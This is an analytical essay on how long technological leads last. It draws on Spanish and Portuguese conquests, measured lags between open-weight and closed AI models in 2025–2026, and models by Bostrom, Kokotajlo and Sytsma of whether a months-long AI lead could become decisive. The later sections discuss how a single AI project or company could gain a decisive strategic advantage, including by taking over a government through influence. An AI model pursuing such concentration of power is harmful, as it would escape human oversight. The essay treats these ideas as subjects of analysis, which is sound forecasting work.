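When Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521, Spaniards made up only about 1% of his army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, and the two sides may have been about equal in size. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight books, Dyck (2024) calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. One of the books, by Stefan Rinke, treats the city's fall as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of the region. According to another, the conquest of Guatemala was at least as much an Indigenous project as a Spanish one. The historian Matthew Restall sees the whole conquest as in many respects a civil war, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

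J. C. Sharman extends this to other continents in *Myths of military revolution* (2018). He argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the innovations that transformed war within Europe. In his view, before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded mainly because they could win local allies, and especially because they deferred to powerful states.

Kokotajlo counts the alliances as evidence of the Spaniards' diplomatic skill. Skill probably helped, but Restall points out that local leaders often approached the Spaniards first, for their own reasons. The Tlaxcalans had a powerful enemy and would have had reason to welcome any strong newcomer. The size of the coalition is therefore a poor measure of Cortés's diplomatic skill.

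The Spaniards still ended up in charge of the war, even though their allies did most of the fighting. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the quarreling Spaniards off against each other and prevailed. One likely reason is that more Spaniards kept arriving.

### Support from home

Kokotajlo describes the conquests as close to private groups conquering states, with little help from home. For Spain, this is mostly right about funding. The crown usually licensed expeditions and left their leaders to pay for them, according to *The Adelantado Juan Velez de Guevara and the Colonisation of the Chocó*. The leaders kept most of the treasure they found, and the state generally sent officials to take over after about a year, according to World History Encyclopedia.

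But the expeditions did have support in other ways. Spain already had colonies in the Caribbean and Panama, where merchants sold weapons on credit and adventurers were waiting for a chance to get rich. Cortés's force roughly doubled, largely because he took over the men who had come to arrest him. Pizarro's grew from 168 to more than 1,000. Manco Inca destroyed four columns of reinforcements and still faced more, and neither the Incas nor the Aztecs could attack the bases that Spanish reinforcements came from. Afonso had even more support, since he was a royal commander carrying out a royal plan.

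### Counting the failures

Whether the conquistadors really had few failures depends on which expeditions we count. To avoid choosing by outcome, we could include any expedition that:

- arrived between 1510 and 1539;
- served the Spanish or Portuguese crown with fewer than 2,000 Europeans;
- wanted a permanent hold on land or a port that no European power already ruled.

It succeeds if it took its main target and Europeans still held that target five years later. Sixteen of the better-known expeditions fit this rule:

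| Arrived | Leader and target | What happened | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1510 | Afonso, Goa | Took it, lost it and retook it within the year | Yes |
| 1511 | Afonso, Malacca | Took it | Yes |
| 1513 | Afonso, Aden | Retreated after his scaling ladders broke | No |
| 1515 | Afonso, Hormuz | Took control and built a fort | Yes |
| 1519 | Cortés, Aztec empire | Took the capital in 1521 | Yes |
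| 1521 | Juan Ponce de León, Florida | Retreated and died of a wound | No |
| 1522 | Martim Afonso de Mello, Pearl River, China | Lost two of six ships to a Ming fleet | No |
| 1524 | Pedro de Alvarado, Guatemala | Took control, but faced years of uprisings | Yes |
| 1527 | Francisco de Montejo, Yucatán | Withdrew | No |
| 1528 | Narváez, Florida | Four of about 300 men who marched inland reached Mexico | No |
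| 1531 | Montejo, Yucatán | Withdrew again | No |
| 1532 | Pizarro, Inca empire | Captured the emperor, then the capital | Yes |
| 1534 | Alvarado, Quito | Crossed the snowbound Andes and found rival Spaniards there | No |
| 1536 | Diego de Almagro, Chile | Turned back | No |
| 1537 | Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, Muisca of Colombia | Took control | Yes |
| 1539 | Hernando de Soto, southeastern North America | Died in 1542; about half his men reached Mexico | No |

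Seven of the 16 succeeded, or 44%. The rate changes a great deal with the rule:

| What counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two largest American empires | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Only places with a capital or major port to seize | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Only Asia | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| All 16 expeditions | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| All 16, plus Pizarro's voyages of 1524 and 1526 | 7 of 18 | 39% |
| Only the Americas | 4 of 11 | 36% |
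| All 16, if success means overthrowing an empire of millions | 2 of 16 | 13% |

Pizarro's earlier voyages are a borderline case. He was looking for a rich kingdom to conquer, but Lakeman describes the first voyage as a scouting trip that stalled because of poor planning and bad weather. On the second, most of the men went back to Panama when supplies ran out. The Ming navy also won a battle in 1521, when more than 50 junks drove the Portuguese from a trading post near the Pearl River. The table leaves out this battle because the Portuguese were defending a post they already had.

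The list isn't complete. It leaves out the Spanish conquest of Cuba, which began in 1511 and succeeded, and the colony that Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded on the southeastern coast of North America in 1526, which the settlers abandoned within months. Failures were common even among the listed expeditions, and all six to Florida and the southeast, Yucatán and Chile failed. None of these places had a single capital or ruler whose capture would have given the invaders control, though it's easy to find such a pattern after seeing the results.

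The samples are also small. Seven successes in 16 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 23% to 67% (Wilson 95% interval), and two successes in two attempts are consistent with a rate as low as 34%. The attempts weren't independent either, since several leaders appear more than once and the leaders learned from each other.

Commanders also chose their targets. The Portuguese seized ports on the edges of large Asian states but didn't try to conquer the Mughal empire or China, which fits Sharman's point about deference. The success rate therefore covers only opponents that commanders thought worth attacking, and it would probably have been lower against opponents picked at random.

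Still, 44% is a high success rate for forces this small. If the chance of success had been only 10%, seven or more successes in 16 independent attempts would have been extremely unlikely. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that the conquests weren't just luck, but we can't tell from the success rate whether the cause was modestly better technology, isolation, disease or local wars.

### Possible, but how likely?

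Cortés and Pizarro are counterexamples to the claim that a few hundred people can never bring down an empire of millions, even if they needed allies and luck. Kokotajlo's argument works well against the view he was answering, that a would-be conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined.

A single success says much less about how likely the next one is. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

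1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 100 attempts each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. If each has a 50% chance, it is almost exactly 100%. We would expect a famous success in either case, so finding one hardly helps us tell which is true. We also need to know how the other 99 attempts went.

Historians disagree about why the 16th-century expeditions succeeded, and the right reference class depends on the reason, so even an accurate success rate for them wouldn't be a forecast for AI. If Pizarro needed a recent civil war, the relevant rate is for attacks on states in turmoil. If the Spaniards needed opponents who had never seen a horse, it is for attacks on people with no experience of the attacker's technology.

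### Strangers and rivals

Like the Gulf War, the Spanish conquests in the Americas mainly show what a large technological gap can achieve, not how long a gap lasts between rivals who watch each other. The Spaniards' advantage came from thousands of years of separate development, and the Aztecs had no chance to follow Spanish progress and respond to it. Pizarro knew well what had happened in Mexico, but the Incas seem not to have heard about it.

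The technological gap began to narrow once the two sides met. Dyck notes that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. But they had already lost their emperor and capital, and they had little time to build an industry or train an army in new methods.

The Indian Ocean is a better guide to how long a lead lasts between societies in contact. The Portuguese lead in naval gunnery there was short. When a Portuguese fleet bombarded Calicut in 1500, nobody fired back effectively. Two years later, 18 Portuguese ships defeated about 90 from Kerala, whose guns were too small to damage the Portuguese hulls. But in 1508, at Chaul, a fleet from Egypt and western India beat the Portuguese and sank their commander's ship with the help of a large gun. The Portuguese won the next major battle, at Diu in 1509, though Subrahmanyam and Parker attribute this mainly to the Egyptians'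 local allies abandoning them.

Western India already had guns before the Portuguese came, and contacts with the Ottomans and Egypt helped improve them. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque was telling his king that Goa made better iron guns than Germany. Indian rulers also hired foreign experts, including perhaps 5,000 European renegades by 1600. Goa nevertheless stayed Portuguese until 1961. The Portuguese had used a brief advantage at sea to take ports, and their artillery fortresses usually held off local armies after that advantage had shrunk.

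Japan in the 1850s is another contrast. It was far behind the United States in military technology when an American fleet arrived to force open its ports, but Dutch traders had warned its government that the ships were coming. The man in charge kept well away from the visitors, so they had no chance to seize him as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa. Japan then modernized without being conquered. This fits Kokotajlo's view that experience mattered as well as equipment, and it suggests that a technological gap is less dangerous to a society that knows about it in advance.

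## How long do leads in AI last now?

AI companies are in much closer contact than Portugal and its rivals were. A company can try a competitor's new model on the day it comes out, and outside testers soon publish scores for it, so researchers can often date a lead to the day. In 2025 and 2026, followers usually reached a leader's level within about two to ten months. By comparison, competitors took an average of 3.4 years to enter the markets for new products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

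### Measuring the lag

Most comparisons are between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well.

The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

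The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model sets a new record, and it grows by a day every day until the next record. If a new record came every 90 days, always 64 days behind the closed models, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109.

A follower's score also usually falls between the scores of two leading models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three ways to measure the lag when this happens. Counting from the leading model just above the follower makes the lag too short, and counting from the one just below makes it too long. scaling01 prefers the third way, which is to fit smooth curves to both sets of scores and compare the curves.

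Raschka measures a model's lag from the release date of the model above it, and this choice can change the estimate a lot. He puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, counting from the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. But Llama hadn't necessarily caught up with GPT-4o. On a different set of tests, SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* gives Llama 86 points and GPT-4o 95.5. The first open-weight model to roughly match GPT-4o on those tests was DeepSeek V3, which came out 227 days after GPT-4o.

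### Leads that nobody has matched yet

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and on 3 December it had the highest score on Raschka's chart, 368. No open-weight model had matched it, so its lead over them was 24 days and censored, meaning it had not yet ended. Kimi's 93 days measure the age of the level open-weight models have now reached, not how long they will need to reach 368.

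Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, call these the backward-looking and forward-looking questions. For each of 17 tests, they measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. The gap between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 was 4.3 months.

They dated each lag by when the open-weight model caught up. If they had used the closed model's date instead, recent lags would have looked too short, because the average would have left out closed models that open-weight models had not yet matched.

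### Public and private tests

The answer also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. Ihle and colleagues found that open-weight models were about four to six months behind on nine public tests, but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. They suspect that developers of open-weight models tune their models more to the public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data.

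The private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of two supposedly private tests, which could have raised their models' scores. Even so, Ihle and colleagues guess that the lag on real work is longer than on any test, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

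### The main estimates

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Lee and Barry (2026) used a version of the index for hacking skills to compare open and closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

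| Comparison | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models | From 2023, including models of December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Models of June 2026 and earlier | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
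| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| Best Chinese open-weight model and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The four-month average comes from a lenient rule. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average to six months. The gap in scores also supports the higher figure. It averaged 8 index points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

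Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and put the lead at about 4.4 months.

The longest lag between the two countries was the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Open-weight models as a group were closer to the leaders then, partly because Meta was releasing strong ones. Ihle and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models were notably further behind than the whole group until July 2024, but that the two lags have been about the same since.

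Every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, as was the record-holder in November 2026. The American lead has therefore lasted more than three years and hasn't ended, although China has usually been well under a year behind.

In hacking, the lag depends on the kind of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as a model that was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI's internal tests found lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

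Lee and Barry's figure of six to seven months doesn't necessarily mean that the lag then grew again. AISI counted from one release to another, but Lee and Barry counted back from October, at least four weeks after Zhipu released GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in their comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 160, which is between the closed models' scores of 157 in March and 165 in April (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

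The 165 belonged to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. In an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself, and that GLM-5.3 could do so about five months later. By September, then, at least one open-weight model had this ability too, but Mythos Preview still led in quality, since no open-weight model had matched its score by late October.

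### Is the lag shrinking?

Estimates that express the gap as a percentage can make it seem that China has nearly caught up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 9% behind American ones in May 2026 and 6% behind in June, after averaging 10 to 15% behind over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

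These are differences in score, which can shrink while the lag in time stays the same. Suppose the best model on a test with a maximum of 100 scores 80, then 88, 93 and 96 at six-month intervals, and a follower always gets the same scores six months later. The follower is 9% behind at first, then 5%, then 3%, because scores are nearing the maximum, but it is always six months behind. Some of the change in June was real progress, though, since GLM-5.2 had just reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, which is software work that a model does by itself.

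Extrapolating the lag itself is risky too. In a blog post called *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin, the founder of an AI company, measured how quickly open-weight models were catching up and extended the trend to zero, which implied that an open-weight model would draw level on 3 December 2026. Raschka still measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

The lags at release that Raschka lists show no steady trend:

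| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Ihle and colleagues used other tests and found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since. With so few major releases and such different measures, it's hard to say more than that the lag has stayed within the same range of months since 2024.

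### First place among the top companies

Leads between the top American companies are shorter still. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show how long each company held first place among models with public access:

| Company and model | In first place from | Days until another company passed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 103 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
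| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 70 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | More than 84 |

First place changed hands four times in seven months. The last lead had not ended when the data stopped on 28 May. The median lead lasted 70 days by the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which accounts for the unfinished lead. OpenAI kept the lead in the third row by 0.6 points on 5 February, when it and Anthropic both released record-breaking models.

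It is unclear who was really ahead, because three of the four changes of leader were decided by about a point or less, and the uncertainty in each score was several points. Leaving out OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions would extend Google's second lead from 14 days to 63. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have been roughly tied for much of that winter.

By October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together again. According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 then scored 174. Its five-point lead equals about four months of progress at the recent rate, which is large by the standards of the previous year.

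All these scores describe models that the public could use, and a company might have a much better one in private. Rare evidence about this came in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT can't be solved in less than exponential time. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that it came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic then posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, so it may have found the answer before OpenAI did.

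Two companies are unlikely to solve such a hard problem within days of each other if one is years ahead. But this is only one result, and such coincidences attract attention. A problem that only one company could solve would be better evidence of a private lead, but outsiders might not hear about the result if the company kept it secret.

### What helps followers catch up

A follower can sometimes learn from the leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. The follower sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. AI companies call this distillation. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion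 tokens.

Ho thinks distillation can let a company match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though he calls the evidence patchy. Distillation works less well for small models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 62.1%, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many as R1 scored 33.8%. Companies still need to train reasoning models through large amounts of trial and error. Distillation mostly helps a follower approach the leader, and the follower needs its own ideas or resources to get ahead.

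Followers also copy methods, either from published papers or by working out what a leader must have done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Knowing that something works can help even when the details are secret, because a company can then pursue a method it might otherwise have thought too risky.

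Copying can't explain the shortest lags, though. Some followers catch up quickly because they were already developing something similar. Ho assumes that a new training run takes about three months, even for a company that already knows exactly what to do. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, the model it matched, so Moonshot had probably started work on it before Fable 5.1 was available.

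Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, and they can move to the leader as well as away from it. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. However, the flow of researchers to the United States may be weakening. The Next Web (2026) reports a finding that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

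### What may keep followers behind

The leaders' main advantage is computing power. According to Ho, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. He doubts that distillation and copying can make up for a tenfold difference, partly because the leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models.

A rough calculation shows how much followers have already made up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year. If ability depended only on computing power, a follower with a tenth as much, growing at the same rate, would be

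ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years

or 20 months behind. A follower that is only six months behind performs as if it had half the leader's computing power, since √4 = 2. It must therefore be using what it has about five times as efficiently, which fits Ho's estimate of what distillation can do. Chips also get cheaper for the work they do, so computing power grows faster than spending. That would shorten the 20 months and reduce the efficiency that followers need.

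American export controls are meant to keep the most advanced chips out of China, which can't yet make enough good ones itself. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion in chips to China through Malaysia.

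It isn't clear how much the controls have lengthened China's lag, because nobody knows what it would have been without them. In April 2026 Ho thought it unlikely that the lag would shrink much within two or three years, and quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that it might be growing. Zhipu's own models did well that summer. American companies aren't subject to the controls, yet Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was almost twice as far behind as Kimi in December. Amazon may have had other priorities, but access to chips evidently doesn't guarantee a short lag.

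Leaders can also protect their lead by keeping a model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because outsiders can't distill a model they can't use. Private models also affect how lags are measured. If a company finishes a model two months before releasing it, the true lag behind that model is two months longer than the public dates suggest. But followers have delays too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 to users before it published the weights, so counting from the weights overstates its lag.

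Closed companies may gain a further advantage from having so many users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that these companies could train their models continuously on user feedback. Competitors could copy the method, but they wouldn't have the feedback without a popular product. A company that only publishes weights doesn't see how most people use its models.

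## Could a short lead in AI still be decisive?

A lag of two to ten months is short compared with most historical ones. It could still matter if AI began to improve so fast that a few months brought as much progress as decades once did. Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence*.

### A transition shorter than the lag

In the six Cold War races that Bostrom tabulates, the second country was roughly 1 to 60 months behind the first. He puts the typical lag for technologies that governments care about at a few months to a few years. He compares this with the length of the "takeoff", the transition from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same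 time.

If takeoff lasts about a year, a project can lose even after its own takeoff has begun. Suppose each project needs nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point where the AI does more to improve itself than people do, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches superintelligence when its rival is three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable the competition permanently.

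He also sketches a growth model in which human work alone doubles the AI's ability every 18 months, and after the crossover the AI's own work adds to it. Solving his equation gives the AI's ability *t* months after the crossover, as a multiple of its ability at the crossover:

*u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* = 2^(*t*/18 − 1)

Here is how a leader would compare with a rival that follows the same path six months later:

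| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| 17.97 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 260 |

The lag is six months in every row. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, since ability would become infinite at 18 months and physical limits would have to slow progress before then. The result also depends on his assumption that improvements get easier as the AI gets better. If they get harder, what the last two rows describe might never happen.

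### Counting doublings

If ability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's ability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 32 | 1,024 |

Sytsma cites an estimate that AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that the doubling time could fall to one or two months if AI systems took over AI research. A six-month lag would then mean an efficiency gap of 8 to 64 times, rather than 2. So even a perfect base rate for *L* wouldn't be enough to predict the size of the gap.

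However, *L* may shrink along with *d*. If research became seven times as fast for everyone, a six-month lag would fall to less than a month, and the leader would still be ahead by a factor of 1.8. That factor would rise to 64 only if the follower's delays stayed the same while the leader's research sped up. This is plausible for delays such as building a data center, but less so for figuring out a rival's method, since the follower would have AI researchers too.

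The value of a lead depends on how it is used as well as on its size. If the leader's software is 64 times as efficient, the leader gets the same results from one chip that the follower gets from 64. That could be worth a great deal in a business that needs many chips, but almost nothing in a war that depends on who has more missiles.

The leader's initial size also matters. In the online discussion that Katja Grace opened, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget becoming 10,000 times as productive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that the team would still produce only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. AI companies' budgets have grown enormously since then, so they would need a smaller increase to reach the same size.

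Another participant objected that a project needn't outproduce the whole world to dominate it, because controlling the most important armies might be enough. Christiano himself said that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% of them by value. He thought that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took people by surprise, but that AI was otherwise not much of an exception.

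### Thirty years in four months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that a lead could be decisive even without a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argues that at several times in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. No country ever got that far ahead, so the great powers kept each other in check. But if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of only about four months to three years would give the same advantage. Recent AI lags reach the lower end of that range.

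Kokotajlo thinks one project could keep such a lead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined, by using everyone else's public discoveries and keeping its own secret. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he expects a company to keep secrets better than a whole economy, particularly if it only has to do so for a few years. He put the chance that a single project would be able to take over at more than 30%.

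The 30-year figure is the weakest part. It comes from imagining battles between forces of different periods, and readers pointed out that armies depend on the economy around them. If the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, its tanks might soon have run out of fuel, because Europe then couldn't have supplied enough. Afghanistan is another counterexample. The United States invaded a country whose serious weapons mostly dated from the 1980s and still didn't get the political result it wanted.

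In Kokotajlo's main scenario, the leading project is a year ahead at first and six months ahead midway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but at 10 to 100 times the old speed, they would equal 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times the old speed.

Christiano objected that a company that keeps its technology to itself earns less, and so falls behind competitors that sell theirs and reinvest the money. Kokotajlo replied that investors can support a company for years, and that a government could pay for a secret project out of taxes. One reader noted that a company could more simply sell the use of its product without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies mostly do this now, although it exposes them to distillation.

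### Why faster progress can shorten a lead

To find out how common long leads are, Kokotajlo then asked online for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of their nearest competitors. He said solid statistics would be best, but people replied with anecdotes, including ones about Google's search engine and Xerox's research center in the 1970s, which built personal computers long before most people could buy one. Several people warned that a project can look years ahead because it has no strong competitors, or because rivals are waiting to see whether the technology is worth having.

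In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he identifies a larger problem with his own argument, which had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 private ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival picks up 50 new ideas a year, so the company is two years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival picks up 500 ideas a year and could catch up in about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the company would need 1,000 private ideas.

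If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader's own research would speed up enough to keep its lead in time the same. But if 90% of the ideas the leader uses are public, most of its progress also helps its rivals. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. In the doubling formula, *L* falls as *d* falls.

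Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible if research was concentrated enough, and guessed that one company doing about 30% of the research that mattered would be sufficient. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take over the government through lobbying and other kinds of influence.

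### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma instead asks when an early lead would keep growing by itself. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a situation where a gap in AI makes the leader richer, which widens the gap again, until nothing the follower can afford to do will restore the balance. The definition concerns wealth, and whether the leader could turn that wealth into military or political control is a separate question.

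The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks up to four gaps between them:

- technology, or how good each bloc's AI is;
- deployment, or how widely its economy uses AI;
- hardware, such as chips, data centers and power;
- other capital, in versions of the model where investment responds slowly.

Better technology leads to wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the technology. A richer bloc can also buy more hardware and so use AI more widely. But each gap tends to close as the follower copies, adopts and builds.

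When there is plenty of hardware and investment responds quickly, two equations decide the outcome. If *x* is the technology gap and *z* is the deployment gap, both measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, then once any initial advantage has faded,

change in *x* per year = λₓ*x* + β*z*

change in *z* per year = ρ*x* + λ_z*z*

β is how much deployment improves technology, and ρ is how much technology increases deployment. λₓ and λ_z are negative if the gaps tend to close without these feedbacks.

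A technology gap of *x* keeps up a deployment gap of ρ*x*/|λ_z|. That deployment gap adds βρ*x*/|λ_z| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λₓ|*x*. The lead therefore grows without limit if

βρ > λₓλ_z

and shrinks to nothing if βρ is smaller. Two of Sytsma's example scenarios show the difference:

| Scenario | λₓ and λ_z | λₓλ_z | β and ρ | βρ | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
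| Scaling wall | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.005 | Shrinks |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 and −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | Grows |

The follower copies fairly quickly in both scenarios. In the flywheel scenario, it still falls further behind because the leader learns so much from using its AI.

If λₓ is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement, as in Bostrom's takeoff, and the lead grows regardless of the other values. If hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its AI more widely until it has built more hardware. The condition for a growing lead is then βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ), where μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware and λ_h is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. Scarce chips can therefore protect a lead if the leader can always afford more of them.

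### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader started with an advantage that lasted between 3 and 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. Averaging the versions with fast and slow investment gives these results:

| Initial advantage | Gap closed | Gap grew, but stayed below 100-fold | Leader became 100 times as rich |
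|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

In this model, a longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly affected whether the gap closed, which depends on the feedbacks. A base rate for how long leads last would therefore be of little use in predicting whether a lead in the model becomes permanent.

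The percentages mostly reflect the ranges Sytsma chose. AI improved itself whenever λₓ was positive, and because λₓ could be anything from −0.30 to 0.50, this happened in about 62% of runs. The leader became 100 times as rich in about 78% of those runs and about 5% of the others. Runs with self-improvement produced 1,942 of the 2,024 such cases. If Sytsma had used only negative values of λₓ, the overall figure would have been about 5% instead of 51%.

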